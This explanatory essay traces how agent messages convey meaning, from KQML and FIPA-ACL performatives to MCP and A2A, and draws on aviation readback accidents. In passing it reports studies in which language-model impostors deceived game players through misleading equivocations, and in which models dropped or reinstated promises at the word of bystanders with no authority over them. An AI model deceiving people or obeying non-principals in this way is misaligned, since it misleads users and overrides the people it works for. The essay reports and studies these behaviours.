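People usually work out from context which speech act a message performs, such as asking or ordering. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) explains that agent languages instead mark the act with an explicit label, the performative. An agent could therefore tell a question from an order before reading the content.

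### Two messages, field by field

*The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) includes a KQML message in which an agent called joe asks a server for the price of IBM shares. FIPA's library of communicative acts (2002) includes a message in which agent i asks agent j to deliver a box.

| Field | KQML question | FIPA-ACL request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
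| Performative | ask-one | request | The type of act |
| Sender | joe | i | Who performs it |
| Receiver | stock-server | j | Who should respond |
| Content | (PRICE IBM ?price) | j delivers box017 to location 12 19 | What the act is about |
| Language | LPROLOG | fipa-sl | The notation used for the content |
| Ontology | NYSE-TICKS | (left out) | The vocabulary that gives the terms their meaning |
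| Reply-with | ibm-stock | order567 | A tag for the reply to quote |
| Protocol | (none) | fipa-request | The expected pattern of messages |

The server replies with the performative "tell" and the content (PRICE IBM 14). The reply's in-reply-to field contains "ibm-stock", so joe can match the answer to the question. Agent j replies to the delivery request with "agree", quotes order567 and adds that the order has low priority.

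An ontology is a set of terms for some subject, with their definitions and rules that relate them. An ontology for share prices could specify whether "price" means the last trade or the current offer. The delivery request names no ontology. FIPA's standard for message structure (FIPA, 2002) allows this when agents commonly understand the terms. But nothing in this exchange defines "low", so agent i might expect the box this afternoon while agent j plans to deliver it next week, and both messages would still be valid.

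### What "inform" means

FIPA defined each act in a logic of belief and intention. This is its definition of agent i informing agent j of a proposition φ:

⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩

FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

RE: Bⱼφ

FP is the feasibility precondition, which must hold for the sender before it can properly perform the act. Bᵢφ means i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means j considers one of these more likely without being certain. RE is the rational effect, the result the sender aims for.

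Suppose agent i informs agent j that it is raining. Agent i must believe that it is raining and must not believe that j already has a view about it. Agent i intends j to believe it too, but FIPA doesn't guarantee that j will, because j may not trust i.

If i believes that j is unsure, it should use "confirm" instead, and if it believes that j holds the opposite view, it should use "disconfirm". To choose the right label, an agent must therefore estimate what its partner believes. Cemri and colleagues suspect that language-model agents lack this ability.

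The precondition also rules out some useful messages. At the end of a negotiation, a buyer may want to say "so the price is $5" even though it believes the seller already knows this. People often restate an agreement to make sure they understood it the same way. Under FIPA's definition, the buyer couldn't properly send this message as an "inform".

### Conversation policies and the contract net

Defining each message separately doesn't specify what should come next. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* added conversation policies to KQML, which are rules for permitted message sequences, written as a formal grammar. For example, a "tell" may follow an "ask-if", which asks whether something is true. The "tell" must quote the question's tag and concern the same proposition.

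FIPA used interaction protocols for the same purpose. It warned developers that using its language without one was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". A well-known example is the contract net, which Smith proposed in 1980 as a way to allocate tasks. With FIPA's performatives, it works roughly as follows:

1. A manager sends several agents a call for proposals, such as for a train journey from Frankfurt to Munich.
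2. Each agent sends a proposal, such as the 10.45 express, or refuses.
3. The manager accepts one proposal and rejects the others.
4. The chosen agent carries out the task and reports the result or a failure.

The manager always knows which answers are outstanding, and can set a deadline in the reply-by field. Some of the lead agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios filed their work before a colleague had answered, and a protocol like this could have stopped them. But such a protocol can check only the order of the messages. If the manager wanted a direct train and the agents took "train" to include journeys with changes, they could misunderstand the request and still follow the rules at every step.

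### Why agents with a shared standard failed to understand each other

After about eight years of work on KQML, Labrou and colleagues reported that its implementations generally could not work together. No official body had approved a fixed specification, and research groups had developed their own dialects. Many of the failures had nothing to do with meaning. Each group also built its own services for registering and finding agents, and Labrou and Finin note in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that an agent's name in a message did not indicate its network address.

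KQML and FIPA-ACL defined similar performatives differently. KQML's "tell" and FIPA's "inform" both pass on something the sender believes. In the semantics that Labrou and Finin gave KQML, the sender of a "tell" must also know that the receiver wants the information, so an agent can't use it to volunteer a warning. A "tell" is complete once the receiver knows what the sender believes, whereas an "inform" aims to make the receiver believe it too. Labrou and colleagues concluded that no exact translation between the two languages was possible in general. The closest FIPA equivalent of a "tell" that it is raining is an "inform" that the sender believes it is raining.

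Programmers often didn't implement the formal definitions of the performatives. The logics behind them were often impossible to compute or had no efficient implementation. Labrou and colleagues expected most programmers to follow their own intuitive understanding of each performative instead. In practice, the formal languages partly relied on what words like "tell" and "request" mean in English.

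The everyday meanings of message names could mislead programmers. In FIPA's library, "cancel" means only that the sender no longer intends the receiver to do something. A sender who wants the receiver to stop has to send a separate request, but a programmer who relied on the ordinary meaning of "cancel" would expect the work to stop.

Software that supported FIPA's message format did not necessarily support its definitions of what messages meant. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* says that JADE, a platform for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take the meaning of messages into account. It describes an extension to JADE that could reject an "inform" whose content was an action instead of a proposition. According to Labrou and Finin, using KQML or FIPA-ACL had come to mean little more than reading, writing and queuing messages in the right form.

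Some KQML developers hardly used the performatives, the labels that mark what kind of act a message performs, and sent nearly everything as variants of "tell". A message such as "agent A needs the price of IBM" could then serve as a question, but the receiver had to infer this from the content, which performatives were supposed to make unnecessary. FIPA's definitions blur the acts in a similar way. They treat "agree" as informing the other agent that the sender intends to do the task, so a promise becomes a report of the sender's intention. An agent that agreed sincerely and then changed its mind would have met the definition, even if it never did the task.

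The largest gap was in the handling of message content. KQML software ignored the content except to find where it ended, and left its meaning to the application and the ontology. An agent that didn't recognise an ontology could reply "not-understood", which at least exposed the problem. But two agents that recognised the same ontology and had implemented a term differently would have had no reason to send that reply. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) concludes that FIPA's ontology field "named the problem without solving it", and makes a similar criticism of the newer protocols A2A and MCP.

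### Singh's objection

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that the definitions were at fault. A standard is useful only if people can test whether an agent complies with it, and they cannot if the standard depends on the agent's private beliefs and intentions. Suppose an agent informs another that it is raining when the sky is clear. The agent met FIPA's precondition if a faulty sensor misled it but not if it lied, and the message is the same in both cases.

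Inspecting the agent's code may not help either. Vieira and colleagues give the example of an old program wrapped in software that lets it exchange KQML or FIPA messages. There is no precise definition of when such a program "believes" something. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, notes that developers build agents differently, so there is no uniform way to determine their beliefs and intentions.

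Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. For example, a seller's agent that quotes a price commits itself to honour the quote if the buyer accepts within a set time. Anyone who can read the messages and see what happened next can check whether the agent honoured the quote, without seeing its code. The agent can also keep its lowest acceptable price secret, because honouring a quote doesn't require revealing it.

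Commitments make promises easier to check, but they don't define the words in those promises. If a seller promises 50 boxes of plums and delivers 50 small boxes, the record includes both the promise and the delivery, but it doesn't settle a dispute about how big the boxes should be unless the two sides had agreed on a size.

Pitt and Mamdani (1999), in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, also found fundamental limitations in defining messages by mental attitudes, and used protocols instead. Roughly, a request is defined by the responses that may follow it, which an observer can check. They kept a smaller role for beliefs and intentions, as the link between what an agent "thinks" about a message's content and what it does in response.

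### The defenders' case

Defining messages by beliefs and intentions had a practical purpose. A fixed protocol covers only the message sequences its designers foresaw. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* proposed ARCOL, which strongly influenced FIPA's standard. It argued that agents able to reason about a message's purpose could use flexible protocols, and that developers could add a new service without specifying how it related to every other service.

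Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, argued that agents use messages to build, maintain and disband teams. They defined a request as an attempt to form a joint intention, so the definition has to refer to what both agents intend. This definition suits agents with a common goal better than a buyer and seller, who may want to mislead each other.

Vieira and colleagues solved the verification problem for one programming language, AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak agent keeps its beliefs in an explicit list, so a developer can check what it believes and how a message changes the list. The researchers acknowledge that their semantics is formally limited to agents written in that language, so it doesn't solve the problem for a standard meant for agents from many different developers. Language models also have no such list of beliefs to inspect.

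Labrou and colleagues denied that KQML had failed. They argued that it had shown what an agent language needs, and that its implementations were incompatible mainly because research groups had little reason to make them work together. The lack of an official specification had also left the groups free to experiment. Labrou and Finin had helped to define KQML, so they were not neutral. More motivation might well have fixed the incompatible software, but it would not have made the definitions checkable. Labrou and colleagues accepted that this problem remained and recommended more work on conversation protocols, which concern what agents visibly do.

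### What language models make easier

Language models remove much of the work of parsing messages. They can often read a delivery request in English or in a formal notation, without special code for each. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that developers also no longer have to design and share complex protocols and ontologies before their agents can communicate. For example, an agent can report that a box is damp even if no shared ontology defines "damp".

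Models can also recognise many indirect speech acts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) gives "The music is too loud" as an indirect way to ask someone to turn it down. A KQML agent that received this sentence as a "tell" would probably have stored it as a fact.

A 1990s agent that met an unknown ontology had to stop, and could report that it had not understood. A language model can nearly always find some plausible interpretation and carry on, so a mismatch that would once have caused a visible error can now go unnoticed.

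The type of act is also easier to lose when it has no label. In Sun and colleagues' handoffs, a message could still report that an approval was missing but reduce the ban on proceeding without it to a remark. In speech-act theory's terms, the message kept its content but lost its force. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of language-model teams, recommends standard sets of performatives and ways for agents to confirm what they have committed to before they take important actions.

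### Labelling language-model conversations

If agents don't label their messages, researchers can try to label them afterwards. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players. All the players ran on Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, sorted 34,882 of their utterances into Searle's classes of speech act and labelled 98 per cent as directives.

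The figure of 98 per cent directives is less reliable than it looks. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances agreed on only 72 per cent of them. Gemini labelled the full set three times and gave only 40.9 per cent of the utterances the same label each time. Three runs that each found 98 per cent directives would have agreed on at least 94 per cent of the utterances, so at least one run must have produced a very different mix of labels.

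The mix also depends on the task and the labels. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) sorted messages by intent, with categories such as idea, decision, finding and correction. One of its experiments produced 193 findings, 215 decisions and 102 ideas. Findings report facts, so directives did not dominate in that experiment, although they apparently did in the game. The two labeling schemes are too different for a closer comparison.

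The game also shows why requiring agents to be sincere wouldn't prevent all deception. Of the utterances that Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocations, which mislead while remaining technically true, and only 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods. An impostor could send an equivocation such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" as an "inform" without breaking the rule that it must believe what it says. Even a reliable lie detector could therefore miss much of the deception. These results come from one model in a game that rewards deception, so they don't show how often agents equivocate in ordinary work.

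In a footnote, FIPA acknowledged that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but described such cases as beyond the specification's scope. These cases are a normal part of the work when agents represent different principals, as Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations showed.

### Old designs in new systems

Developers are now bringing performatives back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes eight for language-model agents, inspired by FIPA's. As in FIPA, "inform" means that the sender believes something is true, so Singh's objection applies here too. "Confirm" means that something has occurred, such as a task being completed, whereas FIPA reserved it for telling a receiver something they were unsure of. Two agents could therefore use the same label with different definitions, as agents with different KQML dialects did.

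*G2CP* (2026) combines performatives with public commitments. Its agents exchange operations on a shared graph, a database of linked facts. The paper writes C(x, y, p) for "x is committed to y that p holds". If agent A asks agent B to follow a set of links, the commitment is

C(B, A, execute_and_return(op))

where op is the requested operation. B must return the result or a structured error, and A can run the operation again to check it. If A informs B of some facts, it is committed to their being in the graph, and B can check that too. An audit log makes every commitment visible.

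This largely meets Singh's demand for a test that doesn't depend on private beliefs. But it works because both agents can consult the same graph and repeat the operation. An agent can't repeat a delivery to check that it happened, and a buyer's agent can't search the seller's private files. A statement in the graph can also be false, or contain a term that the agents interpret differently.

Agents that make promises in English also need to know when a promise stops applying. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) observes that an earlier generation of personal negotiating agents kept no record of their promises from one session to the next. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models follow the ordinary rule that the person who was promised something can release the agent from the promise. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them.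 Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them directly to. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise.

Suppose an agent promises Ana a report by Friday, and Ana later says she no longer needs it. A small model might write the report anyway, while a larger one might have dropped it earlier because Ben told it to. Both could understand every word and still be wrong about who had the authority to change the promise. The paper found that an agent could do without an outside record if it kept its own ledger of promises and had the rule about who may release it from them.

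## What today's agent protocols specify and leave to the reader

Today's agent protocols define much less of a message's meaning than KQML and FIPA-ACL tried to. Two are especially widespread. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. A competing protocol from IBM merged into A2A that August, and A2A's first stable version followed in March 2026.

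The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, has been home to both MCP and A2A since August 2026. It has more than 250 members, and its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month. A2A is in commercial use too. For example, Huawei's assistant Celia uses it to hand long tasks to agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

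### How MCP describes a tool

An MCP server publishes a list of tools. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification gives each tool a name, a description for human readers, an input schema that lists the arguments and their types, and optionally an output schema. The model usually decides which tool to call. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) tools page says the model bases this choice on its "contextual understanding" and the user's prompts.

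In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, a client calls a tool named "search" with one argument, "otters". Software can check that the argument is text, but the model can learn only from the prose description whether the tool searches the web or a photo library. *Beyond Message Passing* makes a similar point about a tool called "book_flight". The schema lists what the tool needs, but it doesn't ensure that the caller and the server mean the same thing by a booking. A model might expect the call to hold a seat when it actually charges a card.

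The version of MCP released in July 2026 also removed sessions. Each request is now independent, and a server that needs to keep state between requests gives the model an identifier to send back with the next call. This makes servers easier to run, because any copy of a server can handle any request, but an agent team using MCP has to keep track of its own conversation.

### What A2A puts in a message

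A2A was designed for agents that cannot see each other's internal workings. A client has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). The client works with four kinds of object: agent cards (which advertise what an agent can do), tasks, messages about those tasks, and artifacts (the tasks' outputs). Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field, and most of the fields that describe the work itself are free text.

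| Object | What software can check | What the receiver has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Address, protocol version, login method, accepted media types | The agent's description, and each skill's name, description, tags and examples |
| Message | Identifiers, and whether the client or the server sent it | The text, and any data whose format the agents haven't agreed on |
| Task | Identifier, state and time of the last update | The message attached to the state |
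| Artifact | Identifier and media type | Name, description and content |

An A2A message has no performative or ontology field. If a client writes "can you cancel the order?", the receiver has to decide whether this is a question about its abilities or a request to cancel. In a FIPA message, the performative would show which one the sender meant.

### One task from advertisement to result

Suppose the policy agent from the earlier example wants an outside company's agent to screen its 500 bank transfers. It starts with the company's agent card, which advertises the skill "flags high-risk transfers for human review". Google Cloud's reference calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". A skill lists media types, such as plain text, but has no input schema, so the policy agent learns less about the required inputs than it would from an MCP tool. Ghumare notes that agents read a skill's text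 to decide where to send work, and describes its examples as "closer to product copy than to documentation". The card may carry a cryptographic signature, which can show who published the description but not what the publisher means by "high-risk".

A policy agent might send another agent a file of transfers with the message "please flag the high-risk ones". The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the server to validate the parameters of every request. A client that asks for a list of tasks with 150 per page, for example, gets an error explaining that the limit is 100. The policy agent's message produces no error, because it is valid without a definition of "high-risk".

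Developers can add structure to a request. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for "my open IT tickets" and supplies a schema that requires a ticket number and a description. The schema fixes the format of the answer but doesn't define "open", so the receiver has to decide whether to include a ticket that is waiting for the user to reply. Another example uses an optional extension to the protocol to add map coordinates to the request "find restaurants near me". The receiver then knows the location but still has to judge how far away "near" extends. A receiver that doesn't support the requested version of an extension should normally ignore the extension and proceed, so the client can't count on the coordinates being used.

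Once the company's agent accepts the work, it creates a task and reports the task's state. A2A has nine states, including "working", "completed" and "input required". The protocol supports clarification mainly through the last of these. In the specification's example, a client writes "Book me a flight", and the receiver changes the state to "input required" and asks where the user wants to fly from and to. The client answers "From San Francisco to New York", and neither side has yet mentioned a date. Software can detect that the task has paused, but the client has to read the prose to learn what is missing.

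An agent whose own instructions define "high-risk" as the top severity band would find nothing missing from the request and move straight to "working". It might mention its definition in a progress message, but the policy agent could miss it. The A2A Protocol specification warns that a client that disconnects may miss some status messages, and that agents don't have to store messages in the task's history. The specification also says that clients must not rely on messages to deliver critical information and that results belong in artifacts. A careful developer would therefore have the agent state its definition in the result.

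Finally, the company's agent sets the task to "completed" and returns a list of 12 transfers. "Completed" means that the agent that did the task judges that it finished successfully. No state records whether the client accepts the result. In the specification's simplest example, a client asks for today's weather without naming a place, and the server returns a completed task that forecasts sun and a high of 75°F, also without naming a place. The server may have known the user's location, but the exchange would look the same if it had guessed.

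If the policy agent later realises that the company used a narrower definition, it can't reopen the task, because a message to a finished task causes an error. It has to start a new task and refer to the old one.

### An audit of 18 protocols

*Beyond Message Passing*, published in April 2026, compares 18 protocols on nine dimensions, three for each of its layers. It gives full marks for explicit support in the protocol, partial marks for indirect support or support that depends on the implementation, and none where the specification has little or nothing. These are the numbers of protocols with full marks:

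| Layer | Full marks, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Communication (delivering the message) | Transport 13, security 10, streaming 4 |
| Syntactic (organising its form) | Message schemas at least 12, task lifecycle 6, error handling 5 |
| Semantic (aligning on its meaning) | Context alignment 8, verification at least 4, clarification 3 |

Of the protocols scored, only A2A, Agora and PXP get full marks for clarification. Agora and PXP also get full marks on the other two semantic dimensions, while A2A gets only partial marks for verification. MCP gets no marks on any of the three.

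The audit concludes that protocols are mature in transport and form but weak in meaning. The scores for clarification fit this conclusion well. The other scores fit less neatly, as more protocols get full marks for context alignment than for streaming, lifecycle or error handling. But full marks for context alignment don't imply that agents understand each other. Agent Protocol, a standard way of starting and monitoring an agent's tasks, gets full marks, yet the audit notes that two agents could implement it correctly and interpret similar task descriptions quite differently. Protocols seem to get these marks for keeping a record of the task and its steps, which helps agents share information but doesn't ensure that they interpret it the same way.

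Some of the marks are debatable. The audit gives agents.json full marks for transport, although the specification defines no transport of its own and relies on ordinary web requests. It also credits A2A's agent cards with clear definitions of each skill's inputs and outputs, but version 1.0 of A2A requires only prose and lists of media types. It describes A2A as having communication, syntactic and semantic layers, but the specification's own three layers are its data model, its operations and the formats for sending them, none of which is a layer for meaning. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) may deserve more credit than it gets. A draft of its tools page lets a server respond that it needs more input, after which the client retries with the answers. A2A got full marks partly for a similar state.

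Agora is an example of a protocol that gives agents more help in agreeing on what their messages mean. Two agents first discuss a task in natural language and agree on the fields, their units and the expected result. They write this down in a "protocol document", and later messages identify the document by a hash, a short code computed from its exact text. When a task recurs often, an agent can have its language model write a program that follows the document, so the model no longer has to interpret each request. If something goes wrong, the agents return to natural language and revise the document.

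This could reduce repeated misunderstandings, because the agents have to discuss the terms before they rely on them. But the document is plain text. The hash guarantees that both agents have the same words, but each agent could still interpret them differently and write a program based on its own reading. The programs would then repeat the misunderstanding every time they ran.

### The same team built on MCP and on A2A

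In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same team of agents twice, once with each protocol. The team turned an English description of a subject into a formal model from which software could generate code. One agent wrote the model, and a coordinator sent it to two supervisors. The first used a parser, a program that checks grammar, to find formal errors. The second used a language model to judge whether the result matched the original description. If either found a problem, the coordinator sent the feedback to the writer for another attempt.

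MCP needed less code and coordination, but the developers had to manage the conversation's state and the task's lifecycle themselves. A2A had built-in support for both but was substantially more complex to implement. Predoaia and colleagues present these as observations from one narrow case.

In both versions in the study, the same second supervisor checked meaning. The researchers had designed it and instructed it with examples, and A2A's richer task states did not replace it. The supervisor was also a language model reading English, so it could have misread the description in the same way as the writer.

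### Whether a protocol should do more

One view is that applications and models should handle meaning, and protocols should stay minimal. The designers of MCP left meaning largely unspecified to keep the protocol simple and widely compatible. KQML and FIPA-ACL were meant to specify much more, and *Beyond Message Passing* argues that their dependence on handcrafted ontologies made them hard to scale. A committee would also struggle to write one definition of "high-risk" that suits both banks and hospitals. Language models can interpret a new term from its context, and where precision matters, a bank and its supplier can agree on a schema or an extension.

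*Beyond Message Passing* takes the opposite view, arguing that if a protocol doesn't support clarification or verification, developers have to add it through prompts, wrappers and coordinating code. Their solutions may work locally but accumulate as technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make a system harder to maintain later. Two companies' solutions also may not work together. The Agentic AI Foundation's case for A2A is based on a similar problem, since engineers had been writing custom code for each pair of agents that needed to exchange work. A shared protocol removes the need for custom code to deliver a request, but engineers may still have to write code to establish what the request means.

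The argument for thin protocols is strong against a universal vocabulary but weaker against general procedures for checking understanding, which don't require the protocol to define any business terms. For example, A2A could require a field in which the receiver describes its understanding of the task, or add a state for results that the client hasn't accepted yet. The field would have exposed the narrow definition of "high-risk" before the company's agent screened any transfers, provided that the agent included that definition and the policy agent read it. It would also add a step to simple requests that agents are unlikely to misunderstand.

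### What the documents can't show about behaviour

*Beyond Message Passing* bases its marks mainly on official specifications rather than working systems. A2A's full marks for clarification therefore mean that the protocol lets an agent ask a question, but don't show whether the agent will ask one. An agent using a protocol with no marks for clarification could still ask a good question in an ordinary text reply, or its developer could have told it to confirm every request.

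Agents may not use the features a protocol provides. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, many lead agents never used their messaging tools, and replacing the protocol with a direct relay made no systematic difference. This comparison didn't test whether a protocol that required agents to confirm their understanding would help.

Specifications also change quickly. *Beyond Message Passing* describes MCP as opening each connection with a handshake, but the MCP changelog shows that the July version removed the handshake. Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 A2A guides, including his own, is now wrong about individual fields. An audit can therefore become outdated within months, while agents built on older versions keep running.

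## Evidence from aviation and medicine on readback, standard phrases and structured handoffs

Pilots, air traffic controllers, doctors and nurses also hand over urgent work in natural language. They use standard phrases, structured handoffs and the readback, in which the receiver repeats a message so the sender can catch errors before anyone acts. Two accidents show what these methods are meant to prevent and where they can fail.

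### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, and 583 people died. A bomb at another airport had diverted both aircraft, and low cloud hid them from the control tower. The KLM aircraft was ready to take off from one end of the runway while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along it.

KLM's co-pilot told the tower that the aircraft was ready for take-off and was waiting for its "ATC clearance", which sets the route to fly once airborne and is separate from permission to take off. The controller gave the route, which included a right turn "after takeoff". The co-pilot read the route back correctly and added "we're now at takeoff". While the co-pilot was still speaking, the captain began the take-off.

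The controller took the phrase to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. He said "Okay", then told KLM to stand by. At the same moment, Pan Am's crew reported that they were still on the runway. The overlapping transmissions caused a whistle in the KLM cockpit. The FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the US aviation regulator, quotes the Spanish investigators on how ambiguous the co-pilot's phrase was. When the Spanish, American and Dutch teams first heard the recording together, hardly anyone understood that KLM was taking off.

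The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain, 1978) names the captain's decision to take off without clearance as the fundamental cause and "inadequate language" as a contributing factor. Clearer words from the co-pilot might have alerted the tower sooner, but they could not have changed a decision the captain had already made.

The crew read back the route clearance accurately but, according to the FAA, mistook it for permission to take off. Repeating the altitude and headings could not reveal this mistake because, in the terms of speech-act theory, the crew had misunderstood the type of act and not its content.

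The controller told Pan Am's crew to leave the runway by the "third" exit on their left. They repeated "third", asked again, and heard the controller count "one, two, three", but still taxied past the exit he meant. Both sides used the word "third" but apparently started counting from different exits. One of the pilots wondered aloud how the controller was counting, and the Spanish report says the crew should have asked whether he meant the exit labelled C-3 or C-4. The report treats this error as less important because Pan Am had twice told the tower that it was still on the runway.

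### Avianca 52, 1990

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 from Colombia ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the crew's warning was lost. Controllers had kept the aircraft circling for about 77 minutes in total. Some 50 minutes before the crash, the first officer told a controller "I think we need priority". He said they could wait only five more minutes, and then that they no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, their alternate airport.

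A second controller was listening, but he had started to phone the next control facility and missed the part about Boston. He told his colleague there that the flight could wait only five more minutes, but didn't mention the request for priority or the shortage of fuel. The next facility therefore gave the flight routine handling, including a full circle to space it from other aircraft. The crew believed the controllers had understood, and one crew member said in the cockpit, "They are giving us priority."

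After a failed landing attempt, the captain told the first officer in Spanish to say they were in an emergency. The first officer told the tower, "we'll try once again we're running out of fuel". The captain asked whether he had passed on the message, and the first officer said yes. A controller then proposed a route that would take them 15 miles away before they turned back, and asked whether that was fine for their fuel. The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much."

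The report contains good evidence that the two sides understood "priority" differently. Boeing's bulletins told crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that Boeing's training had left the airline's instructors with the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. The controllers said they would respond immediately to "emergency" or "Mayday", but "priority" didn't require any specific response. Like the two agents with different definitions of "high-risk", the pilots and controllers had learned different meanings, and neither side had an obvious reason to ask what the other meant.

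Even so, several kinds of failure combined in this accident. The second controller left out facts, the first officer softened the captain's message, and the crew managed their fuel badly. The NTSB named poor fuel management and the failure to report an emergency as the probable cause. It listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor and suggested, for example, defining "emergency low fuel" as 20 minutes until the tanks are dry.

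In a partial dissent reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, board member Christopher Hart argued that "Mayday" and "emergency" were already standard terms and would have been enough had the pilots used them. His argument has merit, but the pilots' own manuals had taught them a different word, and a standard phrase helps only if everyone who may need it has learned it.

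### Fixed phrases, readbacks and listening

After Tenerife, the Spanish investigators recommended concise and unequivocal language. They also recommended that controllers avoid the word "take-off" when giving a route, and leave a clear interval before giving permission to take off. Under today's international rules, controllers and pilots use "take-off" only when a controller gives or cancels that permission, and say "departure" at other times. Pilots low on fuel now have two set phrases. They say "minimum fuel" to warn that any further delay could become a problem, and "Mayday fuel" to declare an emergency.

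Fixed phrases also separate receiving a message from agreeing to it. "Roger" means only that the pilot received the whole transmission, while "wilco" means that the pilot understood it and will comply. Performatives did a similar job in KQML and FIPA-ACL. Aviation's vocabulary is small and covers a narrow range of actions, so everyone can learn it in training. Developers whose agents handle invoices, code and customer complaints would find it much harder to agree on such a vocabulary.

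International rules also require pilots to read back the safety-critical parts of an instruction, such as runways, altitudes, headings and speeds, and require controllers to listen and correct any mistake. A controller writing in Flying magazine describes this as making sure that the pilot and the controller expect the same thing. A readback adds little protection if the controller doesn't listen to it.

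A readback can be correct without being word for word. In an example from *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to judge readbacks by the seriousness of their errors, a readback still counts as correct when the pilot says "ehm" before repeating a new altitude. A readback that leaves out an assigned heading is incorrect, because the controller can't confirm which way the aircraft will fly.

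A readback that repeats only the number can be ambiguous. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) gives the example "Down to two five zero", which could refer to a speed or an altitude. Cushing (1995), a linguist who collected examples from incident reports and radio recordings, warned that such ambiguity can cause a message to be misunderstood even when it seems clear to the sender.

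### What recordings of radio traffic show

Most studies of ordinary radio traffic find few wrong readbacks. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of recordings from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. Pilots read back 71 per cent of the 3,576 clearances in full. They made 27 readback errors, fewer than one per hundred clearances, and controllers missed three of these errors (11 per cent).

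Controllers who handle aircraft near airports missed a larger share of readback errors. Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, studied 48 hours of their radio exchanges with pilots. About 1 per cent of readbacks contained an error, and controllers missed or failed to correct 40 per cent of those errors. The paper cites another study of the same kind of exchanges, by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, in which controllers corrected only half the errors.

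The 11 per cent figure rests on so few errors that the true share could plausibly be from about 2 to 29 per cent. But even the upper end is below 40 per cent, so the setting probably matters. Work near an airport is often faster and busier. Developers therefore can't assume that readback will have one fixed success rate among agents.

One exchange from the 1993 recordings shows how a controller can listen and still miss an error. The controller told a pilot to descend, gave an air-pressure setting and ordered a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back 300 knots and the wrong pressure. The controller corrected the pressure, which the pilot had said last, but not the speed.

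Long messages were more prone to error. In Cardosi's recordings, pilots incorrectly read back 0.4 per cent of clearances with one piece of information and 1.4 per cent of those with four. Clearances with five or more pieces made up 4 per cent of the total but accounted for about a quarter of the errors. In a laboratory study, errors and requests to repeat rose from 5 to 12 per cent when a controller gave the same complex instructions at 210 words per minute instead of 156. Speaking speed doesn't affect agents, and they can reread a long message, but a busy sender might check one field of a readback and overlook another.

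The error rate also depends on what researchers count. Prinzo and colleagues applied stricter rules to 51 hours of recordings from 2006 and found a substituted or transposed item in 4.0 per cent of pilots' responses and an omission in 67.4 per cent. Many of the omissions must have been minor, because by the simpler measure full readbacks had become more common since 1993. An earlier study by Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found a similar change near airports, where full readbacks rose from 60 per cent of responses in 1996 to more than 82 per cent in 2004.

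Incident reports reveal what happens when the check fails. For Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, the researchers analysed 386 reports that pilots, controllers and others had sent to a confidential safety system. These are the main types of error:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| The pilot reads back the wrong thing and the controller does not correct it | 47% |
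| The pilot gives no readback | 25% |
| The pilot correctly reads back the controller's own mistake, or states a wrong intention, and the controller does not notice | 18% |

These figures don't show how often each error happens in normal traffic, because people mostly report mistakes that had consequences. But the last row matters for agents. If a controller says the wrong altitude and the pilot repeats it perfectly, only the controller can catch the error, by comparing the readback with what they meant to say instead of with what they said.

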